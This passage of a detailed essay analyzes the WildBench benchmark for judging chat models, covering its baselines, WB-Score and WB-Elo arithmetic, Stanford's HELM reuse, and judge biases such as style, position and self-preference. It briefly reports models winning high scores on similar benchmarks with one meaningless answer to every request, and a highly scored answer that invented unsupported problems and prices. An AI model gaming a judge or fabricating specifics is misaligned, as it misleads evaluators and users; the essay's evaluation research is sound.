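Unlike WildBench's rule, this adjusts strong preferences as well as slight ones and has no sudden cutoff at 500 characters. But it is harder to check by hand, and it too can remove credit for useful detail. Hu and colleagues propose a more direct method, AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a baseline answer in the same length range. That avoids estimating the effect of length, but it requires baseline answers of several lengths for every task.

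How well the regression works depends on which ranking it is tested against. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that it raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.814 to 0.950, but used a version of the Arena ranking that already adjusts the votes for style, including length. Lin and colleagues used ordinary Arena ratings and a different set of 14 models, and in their table the regression lowers the rank correlation from 0.960 to 0.924. One plausible reason is that voters like longer answers too, in which case correcting for length can make a benchmark fairer but worse at predicting how people vote.

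### The 2024 baselines and the models of 2026

All three baselines date from 2023 or early 2024, and the repository still named them in November 2025. A baseline is little help in comparing models that all beat it easily. GPT-4o's lead over Llama-3-70B was less than half as large when the baseline was Llama-2-70B as when it was GPT-4-Turbo, and the best models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B.

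Suppose two current models are much better than Haiku and Llama-2-70B on practically every task. Both earn close to 100 points against each of those baselines, so two-thirds of the comparisons barely distinguish them. If the models are 9 points apart against GPT-4-Turbo, their WB-Rewards differ by only 3. GPT-4-Turbo would also lose most comparisons with them, so the score would depend on how often the judge chooses "much" instead of "slightly". The published WB-Reward tables stop in 2024, so this is a prediction from how the scale works. Don-Yehiya and colleagues draw the same general conclusion from their experiments, that the baseline has to get stronger as the models improve.

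The old baselines can still separate weaker models, such as small ones that run on a phone or successive versions of a small model in training. They could also help developers catch serious faults in strong models. A strong model that loses to Llama-2-70B on a task may have refused a harmless request or stopped halfway through its answer.

To rank today's leading models, a developer would need new baselines from the middle of that group. A small test may be enough to find them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated how informative each candidate was from only ten tasks, and even with three models to compare, the estimates correlated at more than 0.86 with those from the full benchmark. The new scores would not be comparable with those from 2024, but WildBench has published the older models' answers, so a developer could have those answers judged against the new baselines.

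## WB-Score, WB-Elo and the numbers that are quoted as WildBench results

For a WB-Score, the judge grades each answer on its own, from 1 to 10. The prompt describes the grades in pairs. The last column of the table shows each grade on the scale WildBench uses in its results.

| Grade | Description, shortened | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Very poor, makes no sense | −80, −60 |
| 3–4 | Poor, no meaningful help to the user | −40, −20 |
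| 5–6 | Fair, but with factual errors, hallucinations or missing key information | 0, 20 |
| 7–8 | Good enough, but could be improved | 40, 60 |
| 9–10 | Perfect and helpful | 80, 100 |

These descriptions don't distinguish a 7 from an 8, although the difference is worth 20 points. They also leave much to the judge's discretion. Almost any G20 essay could be improved in some way, so a strict judge would rarely score one above 8.

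In the main text of their paper, Lin and colleagues write that a poor response, graded 3 or 4, "does not help" the user, but the prompt printed in the appendix omits the word "not". It is unclear whether the judge received this wording or the error is only in the paper's copy. Either way it probably did little harm, because the word "poor" and the neighboring descriptions make the meaning plain. In the same prompt, the judge is also told to "compare" the response, though there is only one, which looks like a leftover from the pairwise template.

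### What a score of 65.3 means

WildBench's rescaling puts zero at a grade of 5, which Lin and colleagues regard as borderline acceptable. Their tables show the rescaled average multiplied by ten, so

WB-Score = 20 × (average grade − 5).

GPT-4o's score of 65.3 in the paper's main results means an average grade of 65.3 / 20 + 5, or about 8.27. For the average to be that high, the judge must have given it a 9 or a 10 on at least 13 percent of the tasks, and probably on many more. WB-Scores can range from −80 to 100. A score of 50 means an average grade of 7.5, not that the model passed half the tasks.

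Lin and colleagues write that the rescaling helps to differentiate models. It widens the gaps between scores, but it can't change the order of the models or make a small gap more reliable. The lowest score in the main results is Gemma-2B's 6.2, which corresponds to an average grade of 5.3, and all the published models fall within about three grades of each other. GPT-4o leads GPT-4-Turbo by 0.6 points, or 0.03 of a grade. If the judge had marked 31 of GPT-4o's 1,024 answers one grade lower, GPT-4o would have lost its lead.

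If we guess that a model's grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of its score is 20 × 1.5 / √1,024, or about 0.9 points. A gap of two or three points between models could then easily be chance.

### Five dollars per model

Lin and colleagues report that grading all 1,024 answers for a WB-Score took about ten minutes and cost about $5. WB-Reward costs three to four times as much, so a developer testing twenty versions of a model would pay about $100 for WB-Scores and $300 to $400 for WB-Rewards. The quick-start instructions in the WildBench code repository cover only the WB-Score.

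Besides costing less, a WB-Score needs no baseline answers, so there is no baseline to become too weak. The score depends instead on the judge model's standard for what counts as a 7, which can shift when someone switches to another judge model.

### How WB-Elo works

Lin and colleagues also wanted to estimate how a new model would fare on Chatbot Arena before people had voted on it. Judging every pair of models on every task would have cost too much. *WB-Elo Computation*, the team's description of the method, estimates $18,000 for 50 models at $15 a pair. That price seems inconsistent with the paper, where comparisons with three baselines cost $15 to $20, or $5 to $7 a pair. But even at the lower price, judging all 1,225 pairs would cost more than $6,000, while WB-Scores for 50 models cost $250.

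So the team built the ratings from grades it already had:

1. For each task and each pair of models, a program compares the two grades. If they differ by 3 or more, the model with the higher grade wins a "virtual" match. Otherwise the match is a tie.
2. A model that has a Chatbot Arena rating starts from that rating. Any other model starts from 1,000.
3. The program goes through the matches and updates both models' ratings after each one.

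The paper's appendix describes WB-Elo as a merger of WB-Reward and WB-Score results, but *WB-Elo Computation* uses only the WB-Scores.

In a standard Elo calculation, the update is

new rating = old rating + k × (result − predicted chance of winning),

where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and k sets how far one match can move a rating. If a newcomer rated 1,000 ties with a model rated 1,200, its predicted chance was 0.24, so with k = 4 it gains 4 × (0.5 − 0.24), or about one point.

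The three-grade margin is meant to filter out noise, but it also changes what WB-Elo measures. An answer graded 8 can never lose, because beating it would take an 11 and the top grade is 10. If model X gets an 8 on every task, while model Y gets a 10 on 80 percent of tasks and a 5 on the rest, Y has the higher WB-Score, 80 to 60. But Y's 10s tie with X's 8s and its 5s lose to them, so X wins a fifth of the virtual matches and loses none. Among strong models, WB-Elo mostly rewards avoiding bad answers. That may be sensible, but readers wouldn't expect it from a rating based on WB-Scores.

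### The case of Athene-70B

The September 2024 leaderboard sorts 61 models by length-controlled WB-Elo and lists raw WB-Elo beside it. Athene-70B, a version of Llama 3 with further training, has the highest task average but ranks 13th.

| Model | Task average | Raw WB-Elo | Length-controlled WB-Elo | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 1236.7 | 1227.1 | 3,723 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 53.0 | 1220.3 | 1214.6 | 3,247 |
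| Athene-70B | 59.5 | 1198.3 | 1180.7 | 3,175 |
| Command-R-Plus | 36.8 | 1153.3 | 1151.4 | 3,293 |
| Llama-3-8B-SimPO | 37.0 | 1152.2 | 1147.5 | 2,541 |

Length control moves Athene from 9th to 13th, but it accounts for only 8 of the 46 points between Athene and GPT-4o. It lowers Athene by 18 points and GPT-4o by only 10, which is a little odd because GPT-4o's answers are longer. *WB-Elo Computation* doesn't explain how the length control works.

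The other 38 points were there before any length control. The last two rows of the table count against the most obvious explanation, which is that Athene started from a much lower rating than GPT-4o (possibly 1,000, compared with nearly 1,300). The paper lists an Arena rating of 1155 for Command-R-Plus and none for the SimPO model, which should therefore have started from 1,000. Yet these two models have nearly equal task averages and finished one point apart.

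The arithmetic of Elo is another reason to think the starting ratings don't matter much. With 60 opponents and 1,024 tasks, each model could play 61,440 virtual matches. When k is 4 and the opponents' ratings are stable, an undeserved lead halves about every 120 matches. In that case, however, the last few hundred matches decide the rating, so the result depends on the order in which the program processes the matches. *WB-Elo Computation* gives neither the order nor the value of k.

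Athene may also have had more low grades than GPT-4o, balanced by more high ones, and the three-grade margin would count against it. The published averages can't confirm this. I would put little weight on a WB-Elo ranking that disagrees with the grades it came from, at least until somebody reruns the calculation with different starting ratings and match orders.

### Pairwise or single-answer judging

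In WildBench's own results, WB-Reward correlated more closely with Chatbot Arena ratings than WB-Score did (0.973 versus 0.940), which favors pairwise judging. But WB-Reward uses three verdicts per task and WB-Score uses one grade, so the comparison is partly between a larger test and a smaller one.

Models with nearly the same WB-Score can have very different WB-Rewards. Mistral Large and Llama-3-8B-SimPO have WB-Scores of 54.2 and 53.9, but WB-Rewards of −10.5 and 14. Their answers were about equally long on the September leaderboard, so length doesn't obviously explain the difference.

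Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison of single grades and pairwise verdicts in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. They had 12 judge models evaluate 18 models' answers to the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard tasks, and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. With the same number of judge calls for each method, single grades agreed with Chatbot Arena slightly better than pairwise verdicts when the judges were strong, but pairwise verdicts agreed considerably better when the judges were weak.

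The table shows some of their rank correlations. The comparisons with a baseline need about as many judge calls as the single grades do.

| Method | Arena-Hard tasks, GPT-4-Turbo | Arena-Hard tasks, Llama-3.1-70B | AlpacaEval tasks, GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval tasks, Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single grades, averaged | 0.946 | 0.686 | 0.849 | 0.560 |
| Single grades, turned into wins and losses | 0.909 | 0.721 | 0.861 | 0.884 |
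| Win or loss against one baseline | 0.928 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.860 |
| Five verdicts against one baseline | 0.889 | 0.810 | 0.866 | 0.501 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaged grades did best on Arena-Hard's difficult tasks but worst on AlpacaEval's simple ones. WildBench's tasks are closer to Arena-Hard's in difficulty, so this result mildly supports WB-Score. But with only 18 models, a difference of 0.02 means very little.

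The second row is relevant to WB-Elo, which also turns grades into matches. Gao and colleagues explain that weaker judges give most answers nearly the same grade, so the averages hardly differ, but comparing grades task by task keeps the small differences. WB-Elo's margin discards them. With a strong judge on the harder tasks, turning grades into matches made the ranking slightly worse even without a margin.

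The last row is a reason to doubt that "much better" and "slightly better" add useful information, and WB-Reward also uses five verdicts. But it doesn't show that WB-Reward would improve without them. Gao and colleagues reduced the verdicts to wins and losses before they ranked the models, so they did not test WildBench's averaging of points.

Liu and colleagues cannot settle the matter either, because all 15 prompting methods they compared end in a pairwise verdict. Their best method on average is a hybrid called PrePair, in which the judge analyzes each answer on its own and then compares the two. It raised the open judges' average agreement with people to 67.9 percent, from 66.2 percent with the simple prompt. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs designed to mislead a judge, where agreement rose from 53.5 to 61.8 percent. On summaries with specific requirements, agreement fell from 66.0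 to 63.8 percent. Analyzing each answer alone first seems to make weaker judges less likely to be misled by the contrast between the two, but also somewhat less precise.

Single grades look like a reasonable default for a developer with a strong judge and a small budget, but pairwise judging is safer when the judge is weak.

### Stanford's version

The most prominent reuse of WildBench is in HELM, a framework that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) built for testing language models. *HELM Capabilities* (2025) combined WildBench with four other benchmarks, on subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics, and tested 22 models. It used WB-Score instead of WB-Reward for "simplicity and consistency", but changed almost everything else about the WildBench evaluation.

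They used 1,000 of the 1,024 tasks. In place of GPT-4-Turbo, three judges graded each answer: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score is the average of the three grades, which should dilute any judge's fondness for models like itself and still leaves a grade when one judge returns an unreadable reply. The researchers then rescaled the grades so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. A WB-Score converts to this scale as

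HELM score = (WB-Score + 80) / 180.

GPT-4o's 65.3 would become 0.807. A borderline answer with a grade of 5 is worth 0 in WildBench's tables and 0.444 in HELM's.

DeepSeek v3 did best on WildBench in the first HELM results, in March 2025. The first of its answers to score above 0.9, which corresponds to an average grade above 9 from the judges, was a marketing proposal for a real estate company. The user had asked for a list of issues and solutions with estimated prices, but supplied little more than the company's name and web address. The answer provided this list, including a slow website, an outdated design and inconsistent business listings, with a price for fixing each problem. Nothing in the request supported these claims or prices.

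HELM ranks models by their average score on the five benchmarks, and WildBench has little effect on that average unless its scores differ widely. In the WildBench paper, GPT-4o leads Llama-3-70B by 4.9 points. That lead would be 0.027 on HELM's scale and would add about 0.005 to the five-benchmark average. The gap between first and second place in March 2025 was also 0.005, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.679 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.674.

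HELM is no longer a source of new WildBench results. The project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to a notice on Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The existing leaderboards remain online, but Stanford no longer plans to add evaluations, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*.

### Training research and company figures

Researchers who develop training methods use WildBench to show that a method improves a model. The repository lists several models from such projects, including SimPO, Magpie and SELM. The relevant number is the difference between a model's scores before and after training. Llama-3-8B gained 8.2 points from SimPO training in the paper's main results (45.7 to 53.9) and 7.8 on the September leaderboard (29.2 to 37.0), although both models scored almost 17 points lower on the leaderboard.

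Companies such as Mistral have also quoted WildBench figures for their own models, but these are hard to use unless the company names the metric, the judge and the scale. Those details can get lost when results are collected. The website Wizwand, for example, lists 92.6, 26.95, 0.8604 and −1.7 among its best results for tasks labeled "WildBench". The 0.8604 would fit HELM's scale, and the −1.7 could be a WB-Reward. If 92.6 were a WB-Score, the average grade would be 9.63.

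### Which numbers can be compared

Even two figures from the WildBench paper may not be comparable. GPT-4o scores 65.3 in the main results and 59.3 on the September leaderboard, while Llama-3-70B scores 60.4 and 47.8, so GPT-4o's lead more than doubles. Part of the reason is that the September average weights tasks unequally. The published figures fit weights of 1.25 each for coding and reasoning, 1 for math and data, 0.75 for information seeking and 0.5 for creative tasks. But the weights can't explain all of the drop, because each model's September score in every task group is below its overall score in the main results. A different version of the judge is one possible explanation, but Lin and colleagues don't explain the drop.

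| Numbers | Comparable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two WB-Scores from the paper's main results | Yes | Same judge and scale, but a gap of two or three points may be chance |
| A main-results WB-Score and a September 2024 task average | No | Different weights, and an unexplained drop in every group |
| Two WildBench scores from the same HELM release | Yes | Same three judges and the same scale |
| A WB-Score and a HELM score | No | The formula converts the scale but not the judges' standards |
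| Two WB-Rewards | Sometimes | Only with the same judge, baselines and length rule |
| A WB-Score and a WB-Reward | No | One averages grades, the other wins and losses against baselines |
| Two WB-Elos from the same leaderboard | With caution | Starting ratings and match order may affect them |
| A WB-Elo and a Chatbot Arena rating | No | Frequent ties pull WB-Elos together |
| One model before and after training, in one study | Yes | The researchers can hold everything else fixed |
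| A company's own figure and anyone else's | Rarely | Only if both used the same metric, judge, prompt and scale |

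## What sways the judge besides quality

The fourth premise is that the judge's verdict depends only on the quality of the answers. The order in which the answers appear and their length can both distort the verdict. Their tone and the models that wrote them may also affect it, and on a hard problem the judge may fail to identify the right answer. Most of the evidence comes from other benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard, so it applies to WildBench only to the extent that WildBench works like them.

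### Consistent and wrong

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it sees the same answers again, and valid if the verdict is right. In the Python task about deleting images, one script works and the other crashes on Windows but comes with a clear explanation. A judge that never notices the bug might choose the second script every time, which would make it reliable but not valid for a Windows user.

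Judge models can be consistent but still biased or inaccurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for reliability, where 1 is perfect, but had the strongest position bias of the 21. In a study of essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), cheap judges gave almost the same scores each time. But on three of the four essay sets, even the most accurate judge matched human scores no better than two trained raters matched each other.

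Averaging scores over WildBench's 1,024 tasks largely cancels out the judge's random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. If the judge gives confident-sounding answers five extra points, the average will still include those five points.

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, shows how much random error an average can hide. GPT-4.1 compared the same two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts, in both orders, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2 percent of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 changes favored one model and 49 the other, so they nearly canceled out. Most of the changes involved close calls. The outcome changed on 43 percent of prompts where a separate run had found a tie, but on only about 5 percent of those where it had found a clear winner.

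Lin and colleagues report no repeat runs for WildBench. If its judge behaves similarly, a developer can somewhat trust the average but should be cautious about the verdict on a single task.

When Yorke asked the judge for a verdict without reasoning, only 5.6 percent of outcomes changed when the judging was repeated. But the share of ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 percent, so the judge may have become more consistent partly because it picked a winner less often.

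### Style over substance

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested how much different faults in an answer affect a judge's scores. They altered all the Arena-Hard answers of a high-scoring version of Llama-3-8B in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. The table shows how much of its original score the model lost with each alteration.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
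|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The comparison between sarcasm and false facts is not quite fair, because the sarcastic rewrite affected the whole answer while the false version changed only one fact. Many people would also reject an answer that mocked them. The result for compressed answers is more worrying, because the judge penalized brevity almost five times as much as a serious error, even though the model that shortened the answers was told to keep every factual claim.

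A likely reason is that an answer's tone is evident in every line, but a judge can detect a factual error only if it has the correct information.

The same researchers had four judges rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness as well as overall quality. Across the tested models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. This suggests that conciseness had very little effect on the overall score, although the prompt listed it as a criterion. The high correlation with style doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because models that write well are often also more accurate.

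A follow-up asked whether judges' overall verdicts follow from their own ratings of the criteria. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, fitted a formula of this kind to Arena-Hard verdicts:

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

Another version of the analysis included squares and products of the ratings. The ratings left unexplained 26 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, 45 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and as much as 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it judged without reasoning first.

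Not all of the unexplained variation is noise. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject, so correctness might matter most for code and style for a poem. A formula with the same weights for every task would therefore leave some variation unexplained even if the judge were perfect. The stronger finding is that ratings of supposedly separate criteria rose and fell almost together, with most correlations above 0.93. The judges seem to have made one overall judgment and repeated it under several headings.

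WildBench's checklists should help, but a judge can read a criterion and still follow its general impression of the answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. The researchers reversed the meaning of a grading criterion and left the answer unchanged, so the verdict should have reversed too. It did in only 16.8 percent of pairs with Gemma and 32.2 percent with Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been clumsy even though the researchers checked them by hand. But the judges missed so many reversals that clumsy wording probably doesn't explain them all.

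Nobody seems to have repeated these style experiments on WildBench. Its grade descriptions mention factual errors, but how much a fault lowers the grade still depends on the judge. The false-fact test would be easy to run on WildBench's published answers, and the result would be better evidence about WildBench than experiments on Arena-Hard.

### Picking a winner between equal answers

A judge should declare a tie when two answers are equally good. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) first tested this with two identical copies of one answer. On 102 tasks, two Qwen models never preferred one copy to the other.

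The results were worse in a small exploratory study of 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same checklist requirements. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in all 120 comparisons, Qwen2.5-14B in 99 percent and Qwen2.5-32B in 26 percent. Llama mostly reacted to position. Qwen2.5-14B picked the same answer in both orders for 27 of the 60 pairs, so something in the text apparently swayed it.

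Two answers that meet the same requirements can still differ in quality, so Usami and colleagues kept such pairs out of their main study. Their judges were also much smaller than GPT-4-Turbo. The study's more useful finding is that stricter instructions stopped Qwen2.5-32B from naming winners between equal answers but also made it worse at noticing real differences. When one answer met one more requirement than the other, the judge picked the better answer 94 percent of the time under the original instructions and 50 percent of the time under the stricter ones.

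WildBench tells its judge to use ties sparingly, so the judge may pick a winner between two equally good responses. These wins have little effect on the average if they are split evenly between the two models, but they distort it more if the judge keeps favoring the model with the more polished style.

In a more extreme failure, models that give the same meaningless answer to every request have won high scores on similar benchmarks.

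### Favoring its own relatives

In WildBench, GPT-4-Turbo grades its own answers and those of other OpenAI models. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the risk that it favors them, citing a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. One plausible explanation is that a language model learns which words are likely to come next, so it assigns high probability to text like its own and rates that text higher as a result.

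The judge may also favor answers from models that resemble it, a bias that *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) describes as preference leakage. Training can create this resemblance. For example, a model trained on WildChat learns from answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote, and may pick up habits that a GPT judge favors.

WildBench mainly guards against bias by using two models to write the checklists, but GPT-4-Turbo alone still judges the responses. Hiding the models' names doesn't help if the judge is swayed by a familiar writing style.

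Lin and colleagues report no direct test for self-preference. Their results allow a rough one, if Chatbot Arena ratings stand in for quality.

| Model | Arena rating | WB-Reward | WB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | 1239 | 29.9 | 63.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1232 | 20.1 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1169 | −8.5 | 50.4 |
| Command-R-Plus | 1155 | 0.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1143 | 4.4 | 56.5 |
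| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1105 | −33.5 | 42.1 |

Arena voters rated GPT-4-Turbo and Opus almost equally. The judge also gave them nearly the same WB-Score, but it put GPT-4-Turbo almost ten points ahead in WB-Reward. If the judge is biased toward models from its own family, the bias seems to appear mainly in direct comparisons.

Haiku's Arena rating implies that voters would choose it over Qwen1.5-72B about 54 percent of the time, but WildBench's judge put Qwen 13.1 points ahead in a direct comparison. Length doesn't explain Qwen's lead, because its answers were slightly shorter than Haiku's on the September leaderboard.

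GPT-3.5-Turbo's low WB-Reward suggests that the judge doesn't favor OpenAI models, although the model's short answers may explain the low score. The top of the ranking shows no sign of favoritism either. OpenAI models take the first three places in WB-Reward, but they also have the three highest Arena ratings in the table, in the same order.

These comparisons are at best weak evidence. Arena's voters made different requests and have their own tastes, so the judge may not be the cause of a gap between the two rankings. A better test would be to have a Claude model grade the same answers and see whether Opus and Haiku rank higher.

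### Problems the judge can't solve

A judge usually has to solve a math problem or find a mistake in one of the solutions to tell which of two answers is right. If it can't do either, it has to rely on signs such as confidence and neat presentation.

A judge that marks an answer right whenever it matches its own can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose the judge would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model X answers 90 correctly. Model Y answers only 70 correctly but makes exactly the same mistakes as the judge, so it scores 100. X can score at most 80, and only if all ten of its mistakes are also the judge's. Grading more questions of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

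Real judges also read the solution, so they can sometimes recognize a correct answer that they wouldn't have found. JudgeBench measures how well they do this. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) describes it as 350 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with correct verdicts that come from objective checks instead of human taste. The table compares Norman and colleagues' results on JudgeBench with their results on MT-Bench, where human preferences determine the correct verdict.

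| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Correct verdicts on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

These judges look almost equally good on MT-Bench but differ by 30 points on JudgeBench, where guessing would give about 50 percent. Agreement with people is therefore weak evidence of whether a judge can check a difficult answer, partly because people often disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

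GPT-4-Turbo was not among the 21 judges, but it probably would not do much better on JudgeBench than GPT-4o, which came out a little later and ranks above it on WildBench. WildBench's judge is therefore most likely to be wrong on coding and mathematics tasks. Llama-3-70B also had its largest leads over the small SimPO model on these tasks, so the judge can evidently detect large differences. Its verdicts are harder to trust when two strong models both give plausible solutions and only one is right.

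A better prompt helps somewhat. Morandi had Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain the topic as if teaching a beginner, draft ten verdicts and then write a final one after criticizing the drafts. Its accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 64.6 to 78.6 percent, and the teaching step alone accounted for 9.4 of those 14 points. The teaching step needs only one call per comparison, but the full method needs eleven and would make WildBench several times more expensive.

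A judge with high overall accuracy can still often miss one kind of flaw. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a correct explanation and a subtly flawed one for each of about 2,100 questions. The flaw was a made-up fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or an omitted qualification. On 245 hard pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the correct explanation 89.7 percent of the time overall, but only 59.2 percent of the time when the flaw was an omission. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate overall (80.5 percent) but more accurate on omissions (70.5 percent).

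The researchers chose those hard pairs because at least one of their seven judges had failed on them, so the figures understate how judges do on ordinary pairs. But they found a similar pattern on 139 pairs built without looking at the judges' mistakes. The two judges best at spotting omissions were among the three worst overall.

Omissions should be less of a problem for WildBench when the user asked for the missing item, because the checklist probably mentions it. The checklist may not help with the image-deleting task, because the user didn't ask for a warning that the script deletes files permanently. Unless a model included that warning in the checklist, the judge has to detect its absence without help.

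### Three judges that agreed

Lin and colleagues respond to many of these concerns. They also tried GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, and found that the three gave "very similar results" and that the choice of judge barely affected the ranking. They therefore recommend using a single judge, which is cheaper and faster.

The agreement between the three judges' rankings is evidence against strong self-preference. If each judge had ranked its own company's models much too high, the rankings would have differed. But Lin and colleagues give no correlations or scores for the three judges, and don't say how many models they compared. It is also easy to agree on a ranking when the models differ as widely in ability as Gemma-2B and GPT-4o.

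Agreement among the three judges can't rule out a bias they all share. *Style Outweighs Substance* describes an example. It used four judges, including models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the overall score tracked style almost perfectly for each judge.

Two judges can also give similar total scores while disagreeing on many individual prompts. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge on Arena-Hard, the total score moved by only 0.18 points, but the outcome changed on 38.3 percent of prompts. That is 19 percentage points more than when GPT-4.1 repeated its own evaluation.

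Having a panel of judges vote on each answer would remove some individual errors, but fewer than if the judges' mistakes were independent. If 17 judges were each right 70 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong only about 4 percent of the time. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that an actual panel of 17 was wrong on 23 percent of items based on MMLU questions. Unless most of those judges were close to guessing, they must have shared many mistakes. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the panel disagreed with the human vote 34 percent of the time, though some of those votes were surely debatable.

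Ba and colleagues also tried to predict which of the panel's verdicts were unreliable without knowing the right answers. They look for three warning signs: the panel is divided, a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' verdicts would predict, or the verdict shifts when the answers swap places or the grading instructions change. Each sign becomes a number from 0 to 1 that shows how unusual it is compared with other items, and the three combine into

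risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3).

An item with values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 has a risk of about 0.71. In the lowest-risk half of items, the panel was wrong 6 percent of the time on MMLU but almost 20 percent of the time on Chatbot Arena. The method is weakest when every judge confidently makes the same mistake, because only the third sign can then give a warning.

Choosing judges from different companies, as Lin and colleagues did, makes a panel more varied. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges that grade single answers disagree 2.17 times as much across model families as within them, after adjusting for how generously each judge scores. But mixing families did not reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable score.

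Using a single judge was sensible for ranking the very unequal models of 2024 on a small budget. It is harder to defend when models are close in quality or a developer wants to rely on individual verdicts. The fourth premise, that the judge responds to quality, probably holds when one answer is clearly better, but it is doubtful when a polished answer with a hidden error competes with a plain, correct one.

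### Replacing GPT-4-Turbo

WildBench's scoring script sends answers to OpenAI for grading by GPT-4-Turbo, which nobody outside the company can run on their own computers. OpenAI stops accepting requests for a model through the standard API once the model reaches its shutdown date.

Two early versions of GPT-4-Turbo shut down in March 2026, according to a user in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI's 2026 shutdown list also included the name "gpt-4-turbo" but not the April 2024 version it pointed to, so the user asked whether that version would shut down too. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI models, gave November 11, 2025 in its *model retirements* as the retirement date for the April 2024 version, with GPT-4.1 as the replacement. Anyone who wants to use WildBench now will probably need a different judge.

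A new judge can change the scores a lot even if it is just as accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* Accuracy rarely changed much with the design of the test, but switching judges shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. On WildBench's scale, a judge that gave every answer one grade less than GPT-4-Turbo did would lower every WB-Score by 20 points. A reader who compared a new score with an old one could wrongly conclude that the new model was much worse.

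If the new judge were simply stricter by a fixed amount, a developer could add the difference back. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that this often isn't enough, because a new judge may also put answers in a different order or fail to distinguish between them. It recommends testing the new judge on a fixed set of old answers first:

- If the grades have only shifted up or down, the developer can convert the old scores.
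- If the order of the answers has changed, the new judge has to grade the old answers again.
- If the new judge can no longer tell the answers apart, the developer shouldn't use it.

WildBench suits such a test because Lin and colleagues published the models' answers. Regrading all 61 models on the September leaderboard would cost about $300 at the 2024 price of $5 per model. A current judge would probably also catch errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed, so some changes in rank might reflect more accurate grading.

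## Whether the scores agree with people

The main evidence that WildBench's scores reflect human preferences is a comparison with Chatbot Arena. Lin and colleagues measured how closely several automatic benchmarks matched the Arena ratings for hard English requests as of May 20, 2024. They did this for the 14 models that had results on every benchmark, and then for only the six with the highest Arena ratings. They care most about the top six because future models will have to compete with them.

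The comparison uses three measures of correlation. Each is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 when there is no relationship.

- Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when scores are plotted against ratings.
- Spearman's applies the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores.
- Kendall's τ, as before, compares the order of the models two at a time.

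In the table, I have replaced Kendall's τ with the number of model pairs, out of 91, that each benchmark ranks in the opposite order from Arena, because this count is easier to picture.

| Score | Pearson, top six | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 | Pairs reversed, of 91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 | 4 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 | 5 |
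| AlpacaEval | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 | 6 |
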